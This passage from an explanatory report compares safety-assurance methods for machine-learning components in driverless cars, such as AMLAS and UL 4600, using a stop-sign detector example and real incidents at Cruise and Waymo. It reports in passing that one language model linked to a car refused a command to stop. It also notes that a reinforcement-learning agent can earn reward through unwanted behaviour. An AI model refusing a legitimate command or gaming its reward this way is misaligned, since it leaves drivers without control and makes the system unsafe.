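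Label accuracy can matter as much as the choice of images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists decided the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The model was the same, so many of its apparent errors were probably errors in the labels.

Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. The conditions in MLR2 have three or four settings each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for stop signs alone. Hawkins and colleagues give a larger example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps, but the team must look for these gaps systematically and explain why they do not matter.

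The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which other people gather by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. If developers could see a difficult image, they might produce a model that handles that image but not others like it.

### Stage 4: choosing a model

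In the example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network already used in an autonomous truck. They log both decisions and their reasons. Starting from a trained network saves time and computing, and the developers argue that roads look similar enough from a truck. However, the images used to train the truck's network are not in any of the three data sets, so the checks at stage 3 do not cover them.

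Training involves chance, and the developers end up with several detectors that meet the requirements. Suppose there are three, with these invented results on the internal test data:

| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 4% | 0.3% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The developers can reject C, because B is better in both respects. A and B are "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other candidate improves on either in one respect without being worse in the other. To choose between A and B, the developers need to know how the car reacts to a single missed or false detection. The log should record their reasons for this choice too.

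### Stage 5: passing the right test

People who did not develop the detector now test it on the verification data. For each requirement, they must show both that the detector passed and that the test was a fair one. In words, part of the completed pattern might look like this:

- Claim: the detector meets MLR2, the requirement for performance in difficult conditions.
- Supporting claim: it meets MLR2 on the verification images. Evidence: the test results.
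- Supporting claim: these images are sufficient to verify the intent of MLR2 on the roads where the car will drive. Evidence: a written justification of the images.
- Supporting claim: the computer used for the test is sufficiently like the one in the car.

If a detector scores 0.95 on 20,000 stop signs photographed on clear days, the results support the claim about its performance on those images, but not the claim that it meets the intent of the requirement. A score can't settle whether the images are sufficient, because that depends on the purpose of the requirement. The team still has to make this judgement, but the pattern requires them to write it down where a reviewer can challenge it.

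The verification data do not need to be balanced or complete. Testers include many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, and alter existing images if they cannot photograph those conditions. The resulting score therefore does not estimate how often the detector will fail on ordinary roads.

Fog is a particular problem for the cameras in the example. Paterson and colleagues want the detector to be at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver. They suggest adding artificial fog until the detector no longer meets MLR1, and in their illustration this happens at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result supports the safety case only if someone also shows that fog on the intended roads normally stays below that level. Mathematical proofs can supplement the test results for some models, but current methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry.

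### Stage 6: moving the detector into the car

The car's small computer needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the software library the developers used. To convert the detector, they must store its parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The converted detector may give different answers from the one that passed at stage 5. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware to show that the detector still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.

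Hawkins and colleagues also require the team to log the errors it expects from the model and to design the rest of the system to cope with them. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector is right in fewer than 80% of frames, so the system takes the majority result over several frames. If a detector is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority over five frames is right about 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. For example, a sign detector that cannot recognise a faded sign may miss it in all five frames.

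Paterson and colleagues' version puts more weight on assumptions about the hardware, the software and the inputs the detector will receive. Once the car is in use, the team has to monitor whether these assumptions still hold and whether the safety requirements still suit the conditions. But a detector's accuracy is difficult to monitor on the road. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system in operation usually has no correct answers to compare with an image classifier's output.

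### Limits of the method

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the component goes into use, so it does not cover a detector that keeps learning on the road. AMLAS also covers only the component, so it needs a safety case for the whole system around it. Habli and colleagues show how York's companion method, SACE, can supply one. SACE covers the system's hazards, backup components, human oversight, and what happens when the system leaves its intended operating conditions.

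Paterson and colleagues list some basic open questions, including how to set precise measures for a model's safety requirements and how to justify the data properties in terms of safety. Both questions apply to the stop-sign example, since neither the 0.90 in MLR1 nor the equal numbers of each sign follow directly from the hazard.

Outside critics have focused on the resources AMLAS requires and on how it handles changes in a component's environment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS as largely conceptual and dependent on manual work, with evidence that takes considerable resources to produce. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) proposes an extension, AMLAS-r, arguing that AMLAS does not do enough to show that a component will stay reliable when its environment changes, for example through frost or dimmer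 light. A team could list frost and dim light among the conditions in MLR2, so the problem depends partly on how well the team uses AMLAS, and the criticism is stronger for changes that nobody listed.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a component called an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. There is no fixed set of labelled examples to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such components under the name AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages but replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification.

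The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator in which the agent practises. The simulator must behave like the real world (accuracy), cover the intended environment (completeness) and produce inputs like those of the real sensors (relevance). The training plan must make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where appropriate (balance). Developers record the reward function in their log, because an agent can get a high reward through unwanted behaviour, such as always driving in reverse.

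Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before running out of energy, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones. The verification team repeated the developers' random tests and added targeted ones in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Random verification (500 runs) | Targeted verification (250 runs) |
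|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps in a run | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advise a return to stage 3. This shows why verification should have its own plan. But some of the results are weaker than they look. The margin of error on the success rate is about three percentage points for 1,000 runs and six for 250, so neither the pass at 60.2% nor the failure at 57.6% is certain. The requirement for unsafe zones limits how long the vehicle may spend there, but the tests report an average over many runs, and an average of 15.9 steps could include many runs of more than 20.

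### Driving models that follow instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. Such a car may have no separate stop-sign detector, and a passenger might tell it to drive straight through a junction. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach for these systems called RAISE, which does not follow the six stages of AMLAS.

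RAISE starts from the car industry's usual hazard analysis, which looks at what could go wrong in each driving situation. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", the expected results of following a safe instruction. They then give two argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both break the claim down by situation, such as being at an intersection, overtaking or reversing. This is necessary because an instruction such as "stop" can be safe at a junction but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

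Yu and colleagues used the patterns to build a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The safety case's main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the attached context limits this claim to the simulator. The two patterns concern how the model handles instructions, so a developer would still need arguments about its data and training.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to require both patterns. The researchers, from York and Jaguar Land Rover, connected four language models to Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken commands into vehicle controls, and gave each model 30 commands. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models replied in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, which is far too slow for steering.

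A carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model controls neither the training data nor the training, so it would struggle to produce the evidence that AMLAS requires at stages 3 and 4. Feakins and colleagues suggest relying more on the choice of model, tests in the vehicle and monitoring during use. Their safety argument for such a system is unfinished because they could not show that testing and fine-tuning would make the model safe enough, or explain how a safety monitor would work.

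## How does UL 4600 deal with hazards nobody foresaw?

AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have already identified the hazards. UL 4600 covers the whole product and gives developers long lists of hazards to consider before release. It also expects them to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road.

### What the standard requires

UL developed the standard with Edge Case Research, whose chief technology officer was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The 281-page first edition standardised the safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said when it came out, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

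The safety case must cover what UL 4600 calls the "item". UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* explains that, besides the vehicle, this can include infrastructure, services and support processes if safety depends on them. For the car with the stop-sign detector, the item would include the map of stop signs and camera cleaning.

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), gives most of its detail in lists of prompts, which are topics and hazards for the team to consider. The team must address each prompt in the safety case or justify setting it aside. The standard also requires some specific documents, such as a log of hazards, but leaves the overall design process and most methods to the company.

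The company and an independent assessor then check the safety case against the standard, mainly for whether it is reasonably complete and well formed. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for performance, no acceptable level of risk and no minimum number of test miles. Conformance therefore means that assessors accepted the argument, and it does not guarantee any particular accident rate.

The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is current. The changes in the table come from UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) and a summary by UL (2023).

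| Edition | Date | Main content or changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 April 2020 | Safety case for the whole item, with prompts written for cars and light delivery vehicles |
| Second | 15 March 2022 | Revised requirements for the safety case, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking; a new requirement that occupants can get out safely on demand |
| Third | 17 March 2023 | Autonomous trucks; a more precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator; requirements for behaviour after an incident |

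Long lists of prompts can easily become checklists, and a team might write one sentence for each prompt and stop thinking about hazards at the end of the list. The standard states that its lists are not exhaustive, that teams should add their own items, and that meeting every requirement may still not be enough. This is fair guidance, but it doesn't ensure that teams follow it. Much depends on whether the independent assessor challenges thin answers. Even so, a list built from other people's experience will probably remind a team of hazards it would otherwise have forgotten.

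### Why testing cannot find every surprise

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the focus of industry standards on specifically identified hazards suits driverless cars poorly, because the cars operate in an open world and can meet hazards nobody has thought of.

An obvious response is to drive a great many test miles and see what goes wrong. Suppose mishaps happen independently, at an average rate of one every M miles. The probability of driving n miles without a mishap is then e^(−n/M). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in M, the team must drive far enough that a car exactly at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

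e^(−n/M) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 × M

To show with 95% confidence that a car has no more than one critical mishap every 100 million miles, a team needs about 300 million test miles without any. With one mishap it needs about 470 million miles, and with four about 920 million. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) gives a rule of thumb of testing for three to ten times the target interval, and suggests a billion miles with fewer than ten critical mishaps. Fewer than ten is too lenient for 95% confidence, because a car exactly at the target rate would have a 46% chance of passing. The limit for a billion miles should be four mishaps.

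These calculations also assume the car stays the same throughout. Each software update changes it, so the miles driven before it are weaker evidence about the new version. UL 4600 instead requires an argument that combines analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests, for the first version and for every update.

Koopman's heavy-tail argument explains why fixing problems as they appear may not be enough. The tail of a distribution holds the rare events, and a heavy tail holds so many kinds of them that together they make up much of the risk. Koopman compares two imaginary fleets that each drive a billion miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average.

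| | Fleet 1 | Fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average miles between surprises of all types | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during the billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types that appear at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Average miles between surprises after every type seen is fixed | No types left | 1.01 million |

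The first fleet's engineers see each problem about ten times and can fix them all. The second fleet's engineers fix about 1,000 separate problems, which lowers the rate of surprises by only 1%. At that pace, they would need about 69 billion miles to halve the rate and 230 billion to cut it by 90%, even if every fix worked the first time.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how heavy the tail is. A real fleet would meet a mixture of common and rare surprises, so its first fixes would help a lot and later ones less and less. Engineers can also do better by fixing a whole class of problems at once. If a vehicle brakes for a picture of a stop sign on a lorry, they can also train the detector on signs printed on backpacks, T-shirts and posters.

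Combinations of ordinary things make the tail longer. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training images may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but very few scenes in which this difference matters.

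Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that cars will also need to detect when they are facing something new, so they can stay safe without understanding it. A car could slow down, for example, or ask a person in a remote office. Detecting something new is difficult because learned components tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

### Safety performance indicators

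Developers will miss some hazards, so they need data from road use to learn when the safety case is wrong. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, usually taken in operation, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. An accident rate measures overall safety, but it gives little warning if accidents are rare and does not show which part of the argument failed. An indicator attached to a specific claim can give earlier warning and show which part failed.

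The earlier claim was that the detector finds at least 999 of every 1,000 stop signs by the time the car is 50 metres away. On the road there are no correct answers to check the detector against, but a map of stop signs can partly replace them, because the car can log every mapped sign that the detector found late or missed. If the claim is only just true, 10,000 signs will produce ten such failures on average, and the chance of 16 or more is less than 5%. The team might therefore set its threshold at 16 failures.

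When the count reaches 16, the team should treat the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, such as the claim that the car stops at the line. The team should then look for the cause, such as too few test images of signs behind branches or a new sign design in the city. It may have to restrict where the car drives until it has new evidence. If a dangerous event contradicts no claim, the safety case has left out a hazard and needs a new claim.

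An indicator measures only what someone thought to measure, so this one would miss a temporary stop sign that is not on the map. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a broader approach, in which the company looks for unusual situations and near misses of every kind and responds before a similar event causes harm. They warn that the argument must also deal with surprises that occur together, such as snow covering every stop sign in a city on the same morning.

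The heavy tail limits this approach too. Fixing a problem after one near miss prevents only later events of the same type. That would help the first of Koopman's fleets, where each type occurs about ten times in a billion miles, but it would do little for the second, where most types never recur.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

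The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The car's collision software worked out the point of impact from where its sensors had last tracked the object. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not accept this as a place to stop. The car finally stopped when a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered a separate safety response.

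Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash and described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replies in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles, and this was its first pedestrian injury. By that estimate, the fleet had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering at least one such collision over that distance. It would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance.

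A prompt might have worked better. The third edition of UL 4600, which includes requirements for behaviour after an incident, was published more than six months before the crash. A team working through those requirements could have asked how the car would check that nobody was underneath it before it moved, though the team might also have dismissed the question as unrealistic.

In a safety case, the crash would contradict a claim such as "after a collision, the car moves only if moving endangers nobody". It should also have prompted a review of a claim about driving near pedestrians. Koopman points out that the car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone when the car arrived. Cruise's recall of 950 units changed only the collision software. Exponent thought the impact itself might have been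 unavoidable, but Koopman, citing a calculation in Exponent's analysis, argues that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as she entered its lane. They disagree less about what followed, since Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

News of a field event also has to reach the people who maintain the safety case. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within seconds, while it was still pulling over, but the company first classified the crash as minor. About six hours passed before its crisis team worked out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

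The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that it closed the investigation in January 2025, after the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. Less serious events can therefore provide far more data for an indicator than collisions do, although possibly none of these conflicts resembled the October crash.

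### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off, and drivers must wait until it folds back. In the autumn of 2025, driverless Waymo cars began to slow or stop for these buses and then drive past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

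A school bus is a foreseeable hazard because any reasonable list of prompts for American roads would lead a team to it. But in this case, a change to one part of the software unexpectedly made an older feature misfire. This is a good reason for UL 4600 to require a new argument for each update.

Waymo's monitoring worked much as a safety performance indicator should. It detected the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigating a rising rate of such events found the cause. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and had it in all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

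School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more incidents after the corrective update, according to The Washington Times (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a later one, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

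This time the car recognised that it needed help, and the human remote assistant made the error. A safety case for the whole item should cover the assistant's answer, because the car relied on the assistant as a support service, but a safety case for the detector alone would not. The incident also shows why fixing one cause is not enough to close a claim. Tests of the November update could support the claim that the old feature no longer misfired, but not the broader claim that the car stays stopped for a loading school bus, because that also depends on the remote assistants.

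In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The correction may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the defective release was in wide use for only about two months, and even a much lower rate over a longer period could produce more incidents in total. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is only weak evidence that the problem has gone, because police do not see every incident, and the first known one led to no citation.

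In the example of two fleets, Koopman assumes that every fix works. But in the article on edge cases, Koopman cites a press report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is "end-to-end" learning, in which one large network handles most of the driving, because it can be hard to find training data that will correct an unwanted behavior. If so, even a problem that engineers have seen many times may take a long time to fix.

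### What a one-off maturity score would have registered

Suppose an assessor had scored each company's software once, before these events, on elements like those rewritten for the stop-sign detector. Cruise's software could have earned high levels for well-tested code and for validation on the streets where the cars drove. Under uncertainty and sensitivity, a strict assessor might have asked how well the collision software worked when the car's own body blocked its sensors, and lowered the level if nobody had tested this. But no element covers whether a car should move after hitting someone. The crash would not automatically have lowered the levels, since they do not measure performance.

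For Waymo, the date of the assessment matters most. A score from July 2025 would have described the software before it had the defect, and that score could have stayed on file after the August release. NASA's factor for how closely a new use matches earlier ones would not have reflected the change, because the cars were doing the same job in the same cities. An assessor who rescored the new release should have lowered its validation level until someone repeated the tests, but even those would have revealed the defect only if they included a car waiting for a school bus.

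A safety case that nobody updates goes out of date, just as a one-off score does. UL 4600 has an advantage over such a score only if the company revises the argument with each release and acts on its indicators.

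## What happened when these methods were used on real projects?

Most of the published experience comes from research projects, and in some of them the people who judged a method had also invented it. Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in cars, aerospace and healthcare, including systems for sepsis treatment and prostate cancer diagnosis, but leave larger real-world deployments to future work. The four projects in the table have published enough detail to show what the work involved.

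| Project | Method | Who applied it | Who judged the result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK, emergency braking for pedestrians | AMLAS | A Swedish research institute, a university and engineering firms | Reviewers from the same organisations, then journal referees | Two years, including building the system |
| Wildfire alerts from satellites | AMLAS | Two of AMLAS's authors and a satellite company | The same team, using test images from people who had not developed the model | None given |
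| Machine protection at CERN | Assurance case with recorded doubts | An assurance company and a doctoral student | Three CERN experts | 92 working days |
| Production systems at Google | ML Test Score | The score's authors | The same authors, in interviews with 36 teams | None given |

### SMIRK: braking for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believes is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not develop it, although its developers gave the team a workshop. SMIRK brakes a simulated car for pedestrians on country roads. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects anything too unlike the training images. If YOLO finds a pedestrian and the second network does not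 reject the detection, the car brakes with full force.

The safety cage deals with "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian and the driver cannot prevent it. In the tests, spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids represented the objects SMIRK should ignore.

The team verified the detector on 208,884 simulated images. These included children, whom the developers' own test images had left out.

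| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. With the safety cage, it stayed within every limit in the table, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it met all the requirements.

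They also published the code, the images and the whole safety case, so outsiders can check this conclusion. One of two problems in the published figures is that the paper gives two versions of the last requirement. The original wording allowed more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test allowed 3%. With the safety cage the figure was 2.3%, which fails the original requirement.

Another problem is that the safety cage threw away far more correct detections of men than of women. It rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians within 50 metres, and 2,546 of those pedestrians were men. Men and women were almost equally common in the images overall. If that was also true at short range, SMIRK missed roughly 9% of the men within 50 metres, although the limit for pedestrians as a whole was 7%. The average over all pedestrians hid this weaker result. Borg and colleagues did check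 the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the children's results passed easily.

The team then tested the complete system. Six settings, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 of these as scenarios, so that every pair of values from different settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In one of these, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and had barely slowed when it hit a pedestrian running towards it. SMIRK still met its main safety requirement, to start braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

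SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, but this is weak evidence about how it would behave on real roads. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless someone adds it, so the detector had few things to ignore, whereas a real country road has deer, signposts and shadows. The shapes also all shared one simplified radar signature.

Even for this narrow use, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence and argument, and the safety case was large. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what its accuracy figures meant. For instance, if the detector draws a box around only part of a pedestrian, the usual scoring method counts this as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on how to interpret such figures.

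The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most records of which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their study. It would weaken a real safety case more seriously, because a reviewer who doubts a piece of evidence needs to know who produced it.

### Wildfire alerts from satellites

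In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023), Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues applied AMLAS to a neural network that would run on eight small satellites. Two of the four authors had helped create AMLAS, the other two work for the satellite company Craft Prospect, and York's own assurance programme paid for the work. The network marks the pixels that contain fire, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground. The emergency services would otherwise depend partly on NASA's alert service, whose satellites may take up to two days to return to the same place.

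The two hazards are a missed fire and a false alarm that draws firefighters away from a real one. The team derived three main requirements from these hazards: the network should find 95% of fires, locate them to within six pixels (about 180 metres), and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

The developers trained the network on satellite images of South America. An automatic procedure had labelled the fires, and the team noted that it might have labelled intense heat in cities as fire. On 1,000 test images from the same collection, the network missed eight fires and raised no false alarms.

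People from another organisation then collected the verification images, choosing places that differed from the training data, such as farmland in North Dakota and the Tokyo area. The network failed on every urban image, producing large numbers of false detections. It failed on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place. The labels may explain why the developers' tests had not revealed the urban problem. If hot buildings were labelled as fires in both the training and test data, a network that made the same mistake would appear correct. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limit on its use.

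This failure is good evidence for AMLAS's rule that verification data should come from people outside the development team. It is more convincing than a success would have been because the method's own authors reported it.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The network had not yet gone into space, so the team ran it on satellite hardware in a simulation, using real images of Oregon. The team could not use NASA's alerts as the correct answers because they came from images taken at different times. Instead, it inspected the network's 921 detections by eye and counted the errors three ways, each treating doubtful pixels differently.

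| How the team treated doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generously | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately | 4 | 27 |
| Critically | 7 | 96 |

The network easily met the requirement for missed fires in all three counts. Hawkins and colleagues report that it also met the limit of 52 false alarms in the first two counts and "marginally missed" it in the third. But the third count was 96, nearly twice the limit. The limit also applies to a month, whereas the counts come from simulated passes over Oregon. Eight satellites would make many passes in a month, so even 27 false alarms might be too many.

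The limit of 52 false alarms a month is also questionable. NASA's service produces about that many across the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections, but the team used the same number for Oregon alone. False alarms make up about 1% of NASA's detections, while Hawkins and colleagues give the new network's rate as about 3% on the moderate count and 9% on the critical one. Readers can make these objections because the safety case shows where the 52 came from, but the argument pattern did not prevent the team from using it.

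### UL 4600 and confidential safety cases

Outsiders can rarely make this kind of check on a commercial product. Viger, Joyce and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* that industrial assurance cases often contain proprietary information, and that strict nondisclosure policies limit what companies share about their methods. This secrecy matters especially for UL 4600, which relies on an independent assessor to challenge the argument. A carmaker's claim to follow the standard is weak evidence for outsiders unless the carmaker also publishes the safety case or the assessor's findings.

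*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. ISO 5083 would add risk criteria and validation measures to UL 4600's structure of claims and evidence. The combination makes sense in principle because UL 4600 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A team would still have to show that the chosen risk criteria suit its own vehicle and roads.

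*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes similar work in defence, which aligns the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and makes it stricter as the systems become more autonomous. Murali is a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales.

### Measuring the benefit at CERN

Viger and colleagues wanted to measure what it takes to build an assurance case and what doing so reveals, using a system with enough public documentation for others to examine the result. They chose the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If a beam becomes unstable, the protection system must steer it into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds. The system is conventional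 hardware and software with no learned components, so the study is evidence about assurance cases in general.

The team used eliminative argumentation, a method that extends GSN with defeaters. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of the argument, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. In the stop-sign detector's safety case, someone might attach the defeater "unless snow covers the sign" to the claim that the detector finds every sign in time. The team must then either answer the doubt with more claims and evidence or leave it on record as a remaining risk.

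A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a company that specialises in assurance cases, built the case from about a dozen public documents. It had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed it by editing the argument and going through the list of defeaters.

After the review, 94 of the defeaters turned out to be covered at least partly by the public documents, and one was irrelevant. The other ten were relevant doubts that the documents did not deal with in detail. Viger and colleagues take these ten as evidence that the method is useful. They also calculated two scores from the original classification:

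- Precision, the share of doubts the team considered relevant that CERN agreed were relevant: 102 out of 102, or 1.
- Recall, the share of all known relevant doubts that the team had identified: 102 out of 108, or 0.94.

Of the six missing doubts, the team had dismissed two as irrelevant and written three as ordinary claims. The sixth, which was completely new, was that the system monitoring beam losses might process the beam's energy incorrectly.

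The precision score is good evidence that the team did not fill the case with imaginary problems. The recall score is less informative because it counts only doubts that the team or the CERN reviewers thought of, so a hazard that both groups overlooked would not lower it. The ten extra defeaters do not show that CERN learned of ten new dangers, since its engineers may have known about them without describing them in public documents. The performance indicators that the team later proposed, based on the argument, matched measurements that CERN already tracked.

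Writing the safety case took 91.9 working days, including time spent studying the system. Viger and colleagues call this negligible next to their figures of ten years to build the accelerator and roughly 200 million dollars to build its protection system. It looks small partly because the system is so expensive. For a small team developing a stop-sign detector, 92 days would be a noticeable amount of work. The figure also excludes the CERN experts' time and the work of producing the evidence, which already existed, but engineers who already knew the system could have worked faster.

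The study was only partly independent. Three of its authors work for the assurance company and three for CERN, and the company had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that assurance cases are worth their cost, although Viger and colleagues did not invent eliminative argumentation.

One practical result does not depend on the scores. Each engineer wrote the argument for one subsystem, and the group met regularly to look for doubts that involved more than one. They found, for example, that the beam-dumping equipment could safely absorb a normal beam but could not ensure that the beam was normal, so the claim about the dump depended on evidence from outside that subsystem. The car's engineers would face the same problem if one group argued that the detector finds signs and another assumed that the object database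 keeps them.

### Google's ML Test Score

Scoring takes less work than building a complete argument, and Google tried it on a larger number of systems. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, set out 28 tests for machine learning systems in 2017. The score grades readiness for production, and it covers reliability and maintenance more than physical safety. There are seven tests in each of four groups:

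- Data: for example, whether the team has tested the code that prepares the inputs.
- Model development: for example, whether the model works well enough on every important subset of the data.
- Infrastructure: for example, whether the team can quickly return to an earlier version.
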